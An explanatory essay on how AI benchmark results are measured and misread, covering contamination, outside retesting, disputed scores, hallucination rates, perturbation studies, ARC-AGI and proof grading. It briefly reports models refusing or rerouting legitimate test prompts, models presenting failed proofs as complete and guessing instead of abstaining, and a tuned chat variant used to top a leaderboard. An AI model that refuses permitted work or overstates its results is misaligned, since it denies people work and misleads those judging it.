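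A second useful comparison is score against tokens spent, which Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 plots for several tests. On SWE-bench Pro, which tests models on changes to real software projects, Opus 4.8 at minimum effort matched Opus 4.7's best score at maximum effort. Longer written checks can't explain that improvement, but better knowledge or a better choice of first approach might.

The ProgramBench results are less flattering to Opus 4.8. Its pass rate rose from 79% with a budget of one million tokens to 88% with five million, while Opus 4.7's rose from 71% to 84%. Opus 4.8 led by 8 points at the smaller budget and 4 at the larger, and Opus 4.7 with the larger budget beat Opus 4.8 with the smaller. Tokens are also an unreliable unit for such comparisons. When Anthropic released Opus 4.7, it warned that the model's new tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, could turn the same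 input into up to 1.35 times as many tokens.

The most informative addition would be the old model's score from several independent attempts, using as much total compute as the new model. Anthropic's multi-agent runs also use several copies of a model, but the copies work together. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, five copies of Opus 4.8 that could message one another and divide the work scored 85.4%, against 84.3% for one copy. The five also used more tokens. Anthropic's BrowseComp charts don't show results for five separate runs followed by a vote.

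OpenAI comes closer with SRE-Bench, where the model has to work out what a program does without seeing its source code. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks at the first attempt, while Sol solved 55.9%, or 68.7% when any of four attempts could count. The four-attempt figure favors Sol because it assumes someone always picks the right attempt, yet it is still 19 points below Astra's score. Astra's lead on this test is therefore unlikely to come from more sampling. But OpenAI doesn't report the tokens used per attempt, so Astra may have used more, and it may also know more about compiled programs.

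### Contamination, blocklists and private questions

A model that can search the web may find a test's answers during the test, a problem that needs a different remedy from contamination in training.

The simplest safeguard against a model having seen the questions in training is to use a test newer than its training data. The 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad took place on 21 and 22 March, after Anthropic had collected almost all of Opus 4.8's training data. Opus 4.8 scored 96.7% on it and Opus 4.7 scored 69.3%, so recall can hardly explain the newer model's 27-point lead. For older tests, developers can search the training data for long runs of words from the questions, but this misses paraphrases and translations. Testers can also alter the questions and see whether the score drops.

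Another method compares published questions with unpublished ones of the same kind. A model that has trained on the published set should do better on it. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports this comparison for Artificial Analysis's factual-knowledge test. Across 86 models, scores on the two sets had a correlation of 0.991, and the public scores were on average 0.2 points lower. This is good evidence against widespread leakage, although an average over 86 models could hide leakage in one or two of them.

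When a test allows web access, Anthropic blocks sites that it knows discuss the questions. The blocklist can miss sites, so the transcripts also need checking. For Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Opus 4.6 read every transcript for signs that the tested model had found an answer on such a site, and Anthropic marked confirmed cases wrong. A blocklist also can't stop a model from using answers it learned in training.

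Private questions prevent both kinds of leak as long as they stay private. But a tester who runs a commercial model has to send the questions to the developer's servers, so outsiders have to trust the developer not to keep them. ARC Prize calls the set it used for Astra "semi-private". Even if the questions stay secret, a developer can train on thousands of similar puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) concluded that the reasoning of the leading models of 2025 was still "fundamentally constrained to knowledge coverage". If so, practice on similar puzzles would help even if the test puzzles never leaked.

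### How outsiders retest

Artificial Analysis is a commercial firm that sells research on AI models to businesses. It uses the same prompts and settings for every developer's models. It normally counts only the first answer to each question, and it repeats most of its coding and science tests three to five times. Some of its question sets are public, while others are private, such as 657 business tasks that Zapier keeps out of its published benchmark. The firm isn't fully independent of the companies it ranks. Its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026) discloses that Google DeepMind gave it access before release to a model that it then placed first, and the two companies launched a benchmark together in November 2026.

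Artificial Analysis (2026) retested Astra and got nearly the same score as OpenAI on Terminal-Bench 4.0 (59% against OpenAI's 57.9%). On the programming test DeepSWE, OpenAI had Astra slightly ahead of Sol, 74.1% to 72.7%, but Artificial Analysis ran both in Codex and had Astra behind, 68% to 72%. Astra also scored about 45 rating points below Sol on a test of office work, where it took 24 turns per task and Sol took 45. Fewer turns leave fewer chances to inspect a document before handing it in, but the firm didn't test whether that caused the lower score.

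Composite scores are even more sensitive to the tester's choices. On version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average over many tests, OpenAI's launch table gave Astra 61.2, Sol 60.9 and Fable 5.1 65.7. Six days later, Artificial Analysis put Astra at 53, level with Fable 5.1 and 6 points ahead of Sol. The firm appears to have moved to a new version of the index with harder tests, since all three scores fell. If so, the change of tests turned a negligible lead over Sol into a clear one.

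ARC Prize writes its own puzzles and keeps the test set private. It published its Astra results on launch day, so OpenAI must have given it access earlier. OpenAI's announcement also quotes the foundation's Greg Kamradt praising the model. The twelve runs in the table above cost about $360,000 in total. Few outside groups could pay that for each new model, and testing at a single setting to save money is much less informative.

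Outside testers can also lack full access to a model after its release. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Claude Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to the weaker Opus 4.8. On ProgramBench the fallback rate was 100%, so the test measured Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5.

### Two disputed scores

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute funded mostly by philanthropic grants, built FrontierMath, a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. OpenAI paid for the work and received most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI disclosed the funding only in December 2024, around the time OpenAI announced o3, and some of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known about it. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material, and that it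 was withholding some problems for its own tests.

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25% of FrontierMath, when no other model had passed 2%. Epoch AI tested the version released the following April and measured about 10%. It suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness or more computation, or tested on an earlier set of 180 problems rather than the 290 Epoch AI used. ARC Prize, which had tested o3 in December, said that the released version was a different model.

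None of this shows that OpenAI trained on the problems. The ordinary choices behind any benchmark table could account for a factor of 2.5, and a customer who bought o3 because of the December figure got something else. (The level of the scores is now history. OpenAI reports 97.6% for Astra on the current version of FrontierMath's hardest tier.)

The other case is about style. LMArena is a website that ranks models by having people question two anonymous models and vote for the answer they prefer. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a rating of 1417, which put it in second place. The rated model was an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation and didn't offer for download. Its answers were long, chatty and full of emoji. LMArena said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer, published more than 2,000 of the contests, and changed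 its rules. When it added the downloadable version, that model ranked 32nd.

Meta had also had many chances to find a version that voters liked. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants that Meta tested on LMArena before the release. As with the six draws discussed earlier, the highest of 27 scores is partly luck. Voters who can't easily verify an answer also tend to reward one that looks thorough, so a ranking based on their votes is especially poor evidence that a model checks its work.

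### Guessing when the model doesn't know

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), an outside test, measures a kind of self-checking. It asked models 6,000 difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software, without tools or web access. The prompt told the models to answer only if confident and stated that abstaining was better than being wrong. A second model marked each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. In version 1.1, from October 2026, Artificial Analysis cut the test to 3,000 questions by removing those that had become too easy.

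Two of the resulting measures are easy to confuse. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model gets right. The "hallucination rate" leaves out every question that it got right:

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The rate is the share of a model's failures in which it gave a wrong answer instead of a partial one or none, which differs from the share of answers that are wrong. The table shows both per 100 questions, calculated from published scores. The first three rows come from the 2025 test and the last from version 1.1, so the last isn't directly comparable with the others.

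| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% | 56% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 31 | 33 | 49% | 46% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | 62 | 26% | 58% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79 | 12 | 9 | about 57% | 13% |

GPT-5 shared first place for accuracy in 2025, but it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining on four in five of the questions it didn't get right. On a test scored only by accuracy, a model with a 10% chance of being right gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining, so training against such a test encourages guessing. Broad knowledge is also separate from the ability to recognize its limits. Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy of any model on the current test, but it still answers wrongly instead of abstaining on more than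 half of the questions it doesn't get right.

Haiku declined to answer far more often than GPT-5, but when it did answer, it was wrong slightly more often because it knew so little. A low rate alone therefore doesn't prove good judgment, and a model that declined every question would score a perfect 0%. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models, Carbon at medium effort and Argon at high effort, have the lowest rates on the current test, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a far smaller model, is third at 8%.

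In the terms used for checking, a model that abstains is flagging its own candidate answer. Its hit rate is roughly one minus its hallucination rate, or about 43% for Fable 5.2. The false-alarm rate would be the share of right answers that the model had available but withheld, which the test can't measure because nobody sees the withheld answers. Hallucination rates are also hard to compare between models, because each rate covers only the questions that the model failed. A stronger model's failures are probably the hardest questions, including those where a common mistake makes the wrong answer look certain.

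The change from Sol to Astra is easier to interpret. At maximum effort, the hallucination rate fell from 92% to 51%, while accuracy rose by 4 points. If Astra had only declined more questions, it would have lost some right answers too, and accuracy should have fallen. Astra may still decline some questions it would have answered correctly, with new knowledge making up for the lost accuracy. A tester could check by making it answer the questions it declined and counting how many it gets right.

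## Altered and unseen problems

A model that solves a problem by sound steps should still solve it after a change that doesn't affect the logic. Testers therefore change the surface details of a question the model can answer and check whether the model still gets it right.

| Version | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Maya buys 3 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 8. How many does she have left? | 28 |
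| New names and numbers | Tomas buys 7 boxes of 15 candles and gives away 19. How many does he have left? | 86 |
| Irrelevant sentence added | Tomas buys 7 boxes of 15 candles and gives away 19. Five of the candles are slightly shorter than the rest. How many does he have left? | 86 |

A model that memorised the answer to the first version may fail on the second, and one that uses every number in the calculation will answer 81 on the third. But a wrong answer to the second version could also be an arithmetic slip, because 7 × 15 is a little harder than 3 × 12. Three right answers don't prove that the steps were sound, since a developer can generate thousands of such variants and train the model on them.

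### New numbers and small kiwis

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) applied this idea to GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic questions, in *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned 100 of the questions into templates, filled each template with 50 sets of names and numbers, and gave the resulting 5,000 questions to 25 models. In another version, GSM-NoOp, they added statements that look relevant but aren't. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 190 kiwis, but Llama3-8B and OpenAI's o1-mini both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

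The table shows the percentage of right answers for four of the models. The version with two extra clauses is harder because it takes more steps.

| Model | 100 original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

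Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models can't reason logically and instead imitate steps from their training data. The results with new names and numbers only weakly support this. GPT-4o's score hardly moved, o1-mini's rose, and o1-preview's fell by about three questions in a hundred. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models with a method that doesn't treat 50 versions of one question as 50 independent questions. Only eight models' scores changed by a statistically significant amount. The new questions also contained larger numbers than the originals, which was enough to explain the change for four of the eight, so those models may have a sound method but poor arithmetic.

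The drop in scores caused by irrelevant statements is harder to explain away. GPT-4o scored 32 points lower than on the version with only new names and numbers, a drop far too large to be chance, and Długosz and colleagues didn't dispute that part of the work. The reasoning model o1-preview lost about 15 points, half as much as GPT-4o. Giving models eight worked examples of the same question usually didn't help in the ones Mirzadeh and colleagues tried.

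Some of these failures are plain reasoning errors. When a question gave today's prices, mentioned that prices had been 10% lower last year, and asked for today's bill, o1-preview subtracted the 10%. Other failures are partly due to the wording of the question. One question asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The official answer ignores the donation, but a person could reasonably assume that it matters.

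### Newer models, other alterations

The best models of 2026 cope well with some changes that look much more disruptive. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) scrambled problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, in 13 ways, such as reversing the letters of every word or alternating the words of two problems. They always told the model how to undo the change. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were largely unaffected, while the average accuracy of open models fell by as much as 54%. Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the prompts, and those refusals don't measure its mathematical ability. The open models' failures are also hard to interpret, because a model has to unscramble the text before it can start on the problem, and the team counted any answer longer than 32,000 tokens as wrong.

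A much milder change can lower scores more. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026), models had to predict what a short program would do with a given input. GPT-5.2 scored 99.1% on the benchmark's own inputs but about 19.5 points lower on new inputs to the same 684 programs. Gemini 3 Pro did slightly better on the new inputs, so they can't have been harder for every model. GPT-5.2's near-perfect score therefore probably overstated how well it could trace a program, perhaps because of contamination.

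Reasoning before answering doesn't reliably protect a model from such changes. GPT-5.4 in thinking mode lost 14.7 points when the prompt contained typing errors, the largest drop of any leading model or setting in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026). *FormInv* (2026) tested nine models on reworded theorems. The two reasoning models were slightly more consistent than the others on hard theorems, but reasoning made no systematic difference on easier ones. In *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026), just reordering the clauses in a logic problem changed accuracy, and for one type of problem a random order was better.

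The effect also appears in longer tasks. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) tested eight recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, on multi-turn scientific tasks. Their average accuracy fell from 88.7% to 83.2% when the tasks were disturbed. *AgentPerturb* (2026) found that agents with identical scores on undisturbed tasks could see those scores fall by very different amounts under disturbance, so a buyer can't infer this kind of reliability from an ordinary benchmark table.

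### Puzzles that grow

In June 2025, an overlapping team at Apple varied the size of a problem instead of its wording. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used four puzzles that can be made larger one piece at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. The other two puzzles involve swapping checkers and restacking blocks. A simulator checked every move.

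Shojaee and colleagues found that ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on small puzzles. Reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and the accuracy of both kinds fell to almost zero on large ones. The reasoning models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, started to fail on the Tower of Hanoi at seven or eight disks. They also wrote less reasoning as puzzles neared the size at which their accuracy collapsed, although most were well below their token limit. They did no better when the prompt contained the algorithm and they only had to follow it. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models hadn't developed general problem-solving abilities.

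The medium puzzles are better evidence of whether reasoning training helps than the widely reported collapse. On these, the team let Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning and DeepSeek's ordinary model make repeated attempts with the same number of tokens as the reasoning models, and counted a puzzle as solved if any attempt succeeded. That scoring favours the ordinary models, but the reasoning models still did better, so on these puzzles reasoning helped in a way that extra sampling didn't replace. On MATH500, an older set of maths problems, the advantage disappeared.

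#### The replies

The best-known reply was Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Lawsen, who credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people. Shojaee and colleagues had set such puzzles and marked the models wrong for not solving them. This was a flaw in the test, and they left those puzzles out of their revised paper. They also noted there that models mostly failed from three pairs upwards, although the three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 moves.

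Lawsen's objection about output limits is only partly right. At about ten tokens per move, the solution for 13 disks takes 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 the models had. The revised paper therefore stops at 12 disks. But the models were already failing at eight disks, where the solution takes only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this gap and argues that models cut long answers short before they have to. In an earlier rerun, a social media user had found a model writing that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". This can't be the whole explanation, because the models also made illegal moves early on. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40.

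Small errors that add up would explain much of the collapse. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would solve the five-disk puzzle 73% of the time and the eight-disk puzzle 8% of the time (0.99²⁵⁵). Accuracy can therefore drop sharply while the model's skill at each move stays the same. Such errors would also explain why the algorithm didn't help, if the models already knew the method and failed at carrying it out. When Shojaee and colleagues removed the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's output, it still collapsed, and it did worse at eight disks than before, so random word sampling can't be the only cause of the errors.

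Lawsen also ran a small test that asked models for a program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 nearly always succeeded, using fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen couldn't afford many trials. The result shows that the models knew the method, but not that they could have worked it out, because the puzzle is a standard programming exercise and they had probably seen the program many times.

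The results still support a narrower conclusion than the original one, which is that reasoning models of early 2025 couldn't reliably carry out a long, exact procedure in writing, and their checks didn't catch the errors in time. Their skill at one puzzle also transferred poorly to others. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only about four in River Crossing, which Shojaee and colleagues think is because large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web. These results don't establish a permanent limit on what such models can do.

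### Easy questions, sixteen times in a row

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models get easy questions right every time. The Google team wrote 136 questions and three close variants of each, for a total of 544. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Eighteen models answered every question six times without tools.

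The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. They averaged 86% on a stricter score, which requires 16 right answers in a row, four for each of the four versions.

Counting one mistake in 16 as failure inevitably lowers the score. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were spread evenly at random, its single-try accuracy of 97.8% would give it a perfect 16 on about 70% of the sets. It got a perfect 16 on 92.4%, because it nearly always got a few questions wrong and was reliable on the rest. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right, and the other half came from questions that it got right only some of the time.

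Changing the wording or the picture had little effect on average. For the best 12 models, the variants were about as hard as the originals, and a model that failed one version usually got the other three right. One would not expect this pattern from models that had memorised the originals or lacked a skill altogether. The difficulty often came from a particular picture. In one set, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three versions produced only 11 wrong answers in 324 attempts.

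Most of the failures were failures of perception. Claude Fable 5.2 classified 73% of the wrong answers as misreadings of an image, usually a misjudged position or direction or a miscount. Gemini 4 Carbon, as a second judge, put the share at 72%. More reasoning did little to reduce these errors. The table gives Gemini 4 Carbon's score on the 16-in-a-row measure at two effort settings.

| Type of question | Low effort | High effort |
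|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and following procedures | 55.1% | 97.5% |
| Vision | 66.8% | 69.9% |

The model wrote about 29 reasoning tokens per question at low effort and 6,616 at high effort. The extra reasoning raised its score by 42 points on the symbolic questions but only 3 on the visual ones, presumably because a model that has miscounted the mugs will check its reasoning against the same wrong count.

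In 8% of wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or gave the textbook solution to a well-known riddle whose details the team had changed. These errors are the closest thing in the exam to the small-kiwis problem. They make up less than 1% of all answers, though only some of the questions could trigger them. Smaller models also made mistakes in simple text procedures. In 42 of 132 such cases, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then wrote down a different final answer.

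The questions aren't a fair sample of everyday use, because the team kept only those that at least one earlier model had failed. Individuals working without tools got 90.8% of the original questions in the final set right, so the questions weren't trivial for people, and the best models beat a typical person on a single try. Kelly and colleagues didn't test whether people would be right 16 times in a row. People did best on the visual questions, where the models did worst.

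A few failures were unrelated to ability. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer 1.6% of the time, and counting refusals and technical failures as correct would raise its score from 63.0% to 67.4%.

### The same problem in different surroundings

Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, changed only the text around each problem. In one condition, a long extract from Shakespeare's plays came before the problem. In others, the problem followed an unrelated exchange or shared a prompt with a second problem. The table shows the effect of the Shakespeare extract on 400 olympiad-level maths problems.

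| Model | Accuracy, problem alone | Accuracy after Shakespeare | Reasoning tokens, problem alone | Reasoning tokens after Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 29,615 | 23,380 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | 23,090 | 19,879 |

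The extract didn't seem to confuse the models. The reasoning that the team read included a brief remark that the extract was irrelevant, then moved on to the problem. The part where a model would normally check its work shrank most. On a set of easier problems, Qwen3-32B's text up to the first candidate answer became about 12% shorter, and the text after it became 36% shorter.

One experiment showed that the surrounding text itself was responsible. The team took reasoning that was almost finished, deleted the last 64 tokens and had Qwen3-32B write them again, with or without Shakespeare in the prompt. The reasoning before that point was identical in both cases. The model ended its reasoning within the new 64 tokens 21% of the time with no extract and 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare. With the extract, the word "Wait", which often introduces a check, was also half as common.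 The model was more confident in the same work too, giving its highest confidence rating to 85% of one set of partial solutions with the extract, compared with 41% without it.

Rodionov and colleagues then tried to restore the checks by taking reasoning written after the Shakespeare extract and adding an instruction to check everything again. Gemma's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% with the extract still in the prompt, and to 71.8% with it removed, close to its 72.7% on the problem alone. Qwen3.5-27B recovered much less, reaching 69.3% at best. The extra checking also used more tokens, so this doesn't prove that the content of the checks caused the gains. But the same instruction produced better results without the irrelevant text.

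Training on examples padded with irrelevant text restored the length of a small model's reasoning more than its accuracy. After this training, Olmo 3 7B wrote almost as much with 32,000 tokens of unrelated conversation in the prompt as without. But the added text still lowered its accuracy from 96.1% to 89.8%, at least as large a drop as before the extra training (94.5% to 89.1%). A developer who looked only at the length of the answers could wrongly conclude that the problem had gone away.

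The model solves the same text more often when it stands alone, so neither perception nor a badly written question can explain these failures. They are failures of reasoning, and partly of the habit of checking. Golikov and colleagues found something similar when they put several ordinary maths problems in one prompt and marked only the last. All the open models they tested got worse, while the commercial ones held up better. Rodionov and colleagues didn't test the strongest commercial models, and a block of Shakespeare is an artificial distraction. Still, a model several hours into a programming job always has a lot of old text in its context.

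### Where the ARC-AGI tests stand

The ARC-AGI tests use new problems instead of altering old ones. In the first two versions, the model sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks of the first version, and that each task in the second was solved by at least two members of the public. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the interactive third version, in which the model gets no instructions and has to infer even the goal. People can solve all the environments, so the test avoids River Crossing's mistake of including unsolvable puzzles.

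These are some of the scores in ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| 7 October | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.8% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
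| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

The leading models have now essentially solved all three versions of ARC-AGI. The third took only a few months. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on it and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to the blogger ddxgz in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*.

GPT-5.6 solved more than nine in ten of the unseen grid puzzles but hardly any of the interactive environments, so results on one kind of new problem can be a poor guide to results on another. A low score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't show which part went wrong. The model may have explored badly, misunderstood the goal, made a poor plan or lost track of what it had learned. The gap between Astra's scores in the two harnesses shows that memory matters. Since ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* accepts either harness, some of the difference between two entries may come from the harness.

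High scores are more informative. A model can't pass by recalling the answer to an environment it has never seen, and no model could have reached even Astra's 62.7% in the standard harness in the spring. This is evidence that newer models are better at planning in unfamiliar situations, though they get feedback after each action, which the models in the Tower of Hanoi tests didn't. The main remaining doubt is whether they had practice on similar games, because the format has been public since March. Newly proved theorems at least rule out a leaked answer, because nobody had the answer beforehand.

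## Full proofs and new mathematical results

When straight lines join every pair of five points on a circle, and no three lines cross at the same point inside it, they divide the circle into 16 regions. A model could get this answer by noticing that one, two, three and four points give 1, 2, 4 and 8 regions and assuming that the number always doubles. That assumption is false, because six points give 31 regions, not 32. A program that compares only final answers would still mark the five-point solution correct, and reinforcement learning on such marks would make the model more likely to repeat the bad argument.

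A grader who reads the whole proof would give this solution almost no credit, because it never justifies the doubling. Proof grading therefore removes one way for a model to score highly without sound reasoning. It takes far more work than comparing two numbers, and the score's accuracy depends on how well the grader judges the proof.

### Olympiad proofs and who marked them

The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) has six problems, each worth 7 points for a complete proof. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) tested 11 reasoning models on the 2025 problems, starting within hours of their release so that no model could have trained on them. Each model wrote four solutions to every problem. Two former contestants at the level of national olympiad teams marked the solutions to each problem. The researchers wrote the marking scheme because the contest doesn't publish one.

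Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 25%, and most of the others scored below 5%, although such models were already doing well on AIME, where only the final answer counts. The models skipped steps that needed proof and generalised from small cases, as in the circle example. Some boxed a "final answer" when the problem asked for a proof, which the researchers traced to training on final answers. People who sit the exam usually know when they haven't solved a problem, but the models almost always presented their solutions as complete, so they almost never flagged their own failed proofs.

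The models also graded proofs poorly. When the researchers had o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet grade the same solutions, the two models inflated the scores by up to a factor of 20. An automatic grader did better in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), which gave a strong model a reference solution and a marking scheme and averaged several of its gradings. The resulting scores were within about 0.9 points of the experts' on the 7-point scale. When this grader picked the best of 16 attempts at each problem, the chosen proofs earned 4.14 points on average, compared with 2.48 for a simple right-or-wrong grader's choices and 4.62 for the best possible choices. This method can't be used as is on open problems, because they have no reference solution.

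These are the main olympiad results since then.

| Contest | Model | Score | Who marked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| USAMO, March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | about 25% | Former contestants working for the researchers |
| International olympiad, July 2025 | Advanced version of Google's Gemini Deep Think | 35 of 42 points (83%) | The olympiad's own coordinators |
| International olympiad, July 2025 | An experimental OpenAI model | 35 of 42 points (83%) | Three former medallists whom OpenAI recruited |
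| USAMO, March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.3% | Anthropic's own evaluation |
| USAMO, March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.7% | Anthropic's own evaluation |

The cutoff for a gold medal at the 2025 international olympiad was 35 points. Both models wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limits, and both failed on the sixth problem. Google's result has the most reliable marking of the five, because it was marked by the coordinators, who also mark the human contestants and don't work for Google.

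The problems change every year, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but a difference in difficulty can't plausibly explain a rise from 5% to 96.7%. The 27-point gap between the two Claude models is less reliable because it amounts to about one and a half problems out of six.

Two experiments from the summer of 2025 come closer to showing what checking contributed. MathArena, the project behind *Proof or Bluff?*, had the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro write 32 solutions to each problem from the international olympiad and choose the best one. Human judges gave the chosen solutions 31.6%. In *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025*, Huang and Yang (2025) had the same model write a proof, check it as a strict grader would, fix the errors it found, and repeat the process until the proof passed several checks in a row. The model produced proofs for five of the six problems this way,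 and Huang and Yang published the proofs in full.

Both methods used the model's own judgment and a lot of computation, but only the loop let the model repair a proof. This suggests that a model that can't reliably write a proof in one attempt can still find and fix many of its errors when someone organises the work. The evidence is weaker than a controlled comparison because it covers only six problems, the two methods had unequal budgets, and the first version of the loop gave the model a general hint on two problems. People also designed the loop, so they did part of the planning.

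### What Lean checks

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that automates the part of grading that needs no judgment. A person or a model writes the definitions, the statement and every step of the proof in a formal language, and a small core program checks whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Lean catches essentially every invalid step, but it also rejects sound arguments that leave out details, so a proof that satisfies mathematicians may need a lot more work before Lean accepts it.

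Most ways to cheat in Lean are easy to detect. A user can skip a step with the command "sorry" or add a new axiom, even a false one. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* therefore advises users to list the axioms behind a finished proof and accept only three standard ones.

It is harder to check whether the formal statement means what its writer intended. For example, the claim that there are infinitely many primes p for which p + 2 is also prime can be correctly stated as "for every number N there is a p such that p is greater than N *and* both p and p + 2 are prime". If the writer instead puts "*if* p is greater than N, *then* both are prime", the statement is trivially true, because p = 0 is never greater than N and so meets the condition automatically. Lean would accept a one-line proof of this version, and the proof would be valid, but it wouldn't prove the claim about twin primes.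 Lean's reference manual says that a check is meaningful only if the formal statement corresponds to the intended one, and a person has to judge that.

How difficult this is depends on the subject. In October 2026, an OpenAI model proved a large part of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs how the primes are spaced. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) reports that the full hypothesis has since been proved too. The October paper runs to 199 pages, but *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) notes that the formal statement takes only nine lines and uses a definition of the function that was already in Lean's mathematics library. Because the statement is so short and many people can read it, there is little room for a mistake.

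Statements about algorithms need more definitions, because the writer has to define a computer, its running time and how it reads its input. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, gives an example in *Complexity and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026). One step in a well-known proof is that a computer can quickly combine some strings of bits and test the results. The step is so obvious that Fortnow had left it out of an earlier account of the proof, yet it is very complicated to formalise. A person has to read each additional definition and could misread it.

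### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The most closely examined AI-found theorem about algorithms came at the end of October 2026. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions can all hold at once. Each condition involves up to three yes-or-no variables, such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true". With n variables, there are 2ⁿ combinations to try. Researchers had found faster methods than trying them all, but their running time still grew as a fixed number raised to the power n.

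In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that there is a constant c above zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2ᶜⁿ. Researchers later derived the hardness of many other problems from it.

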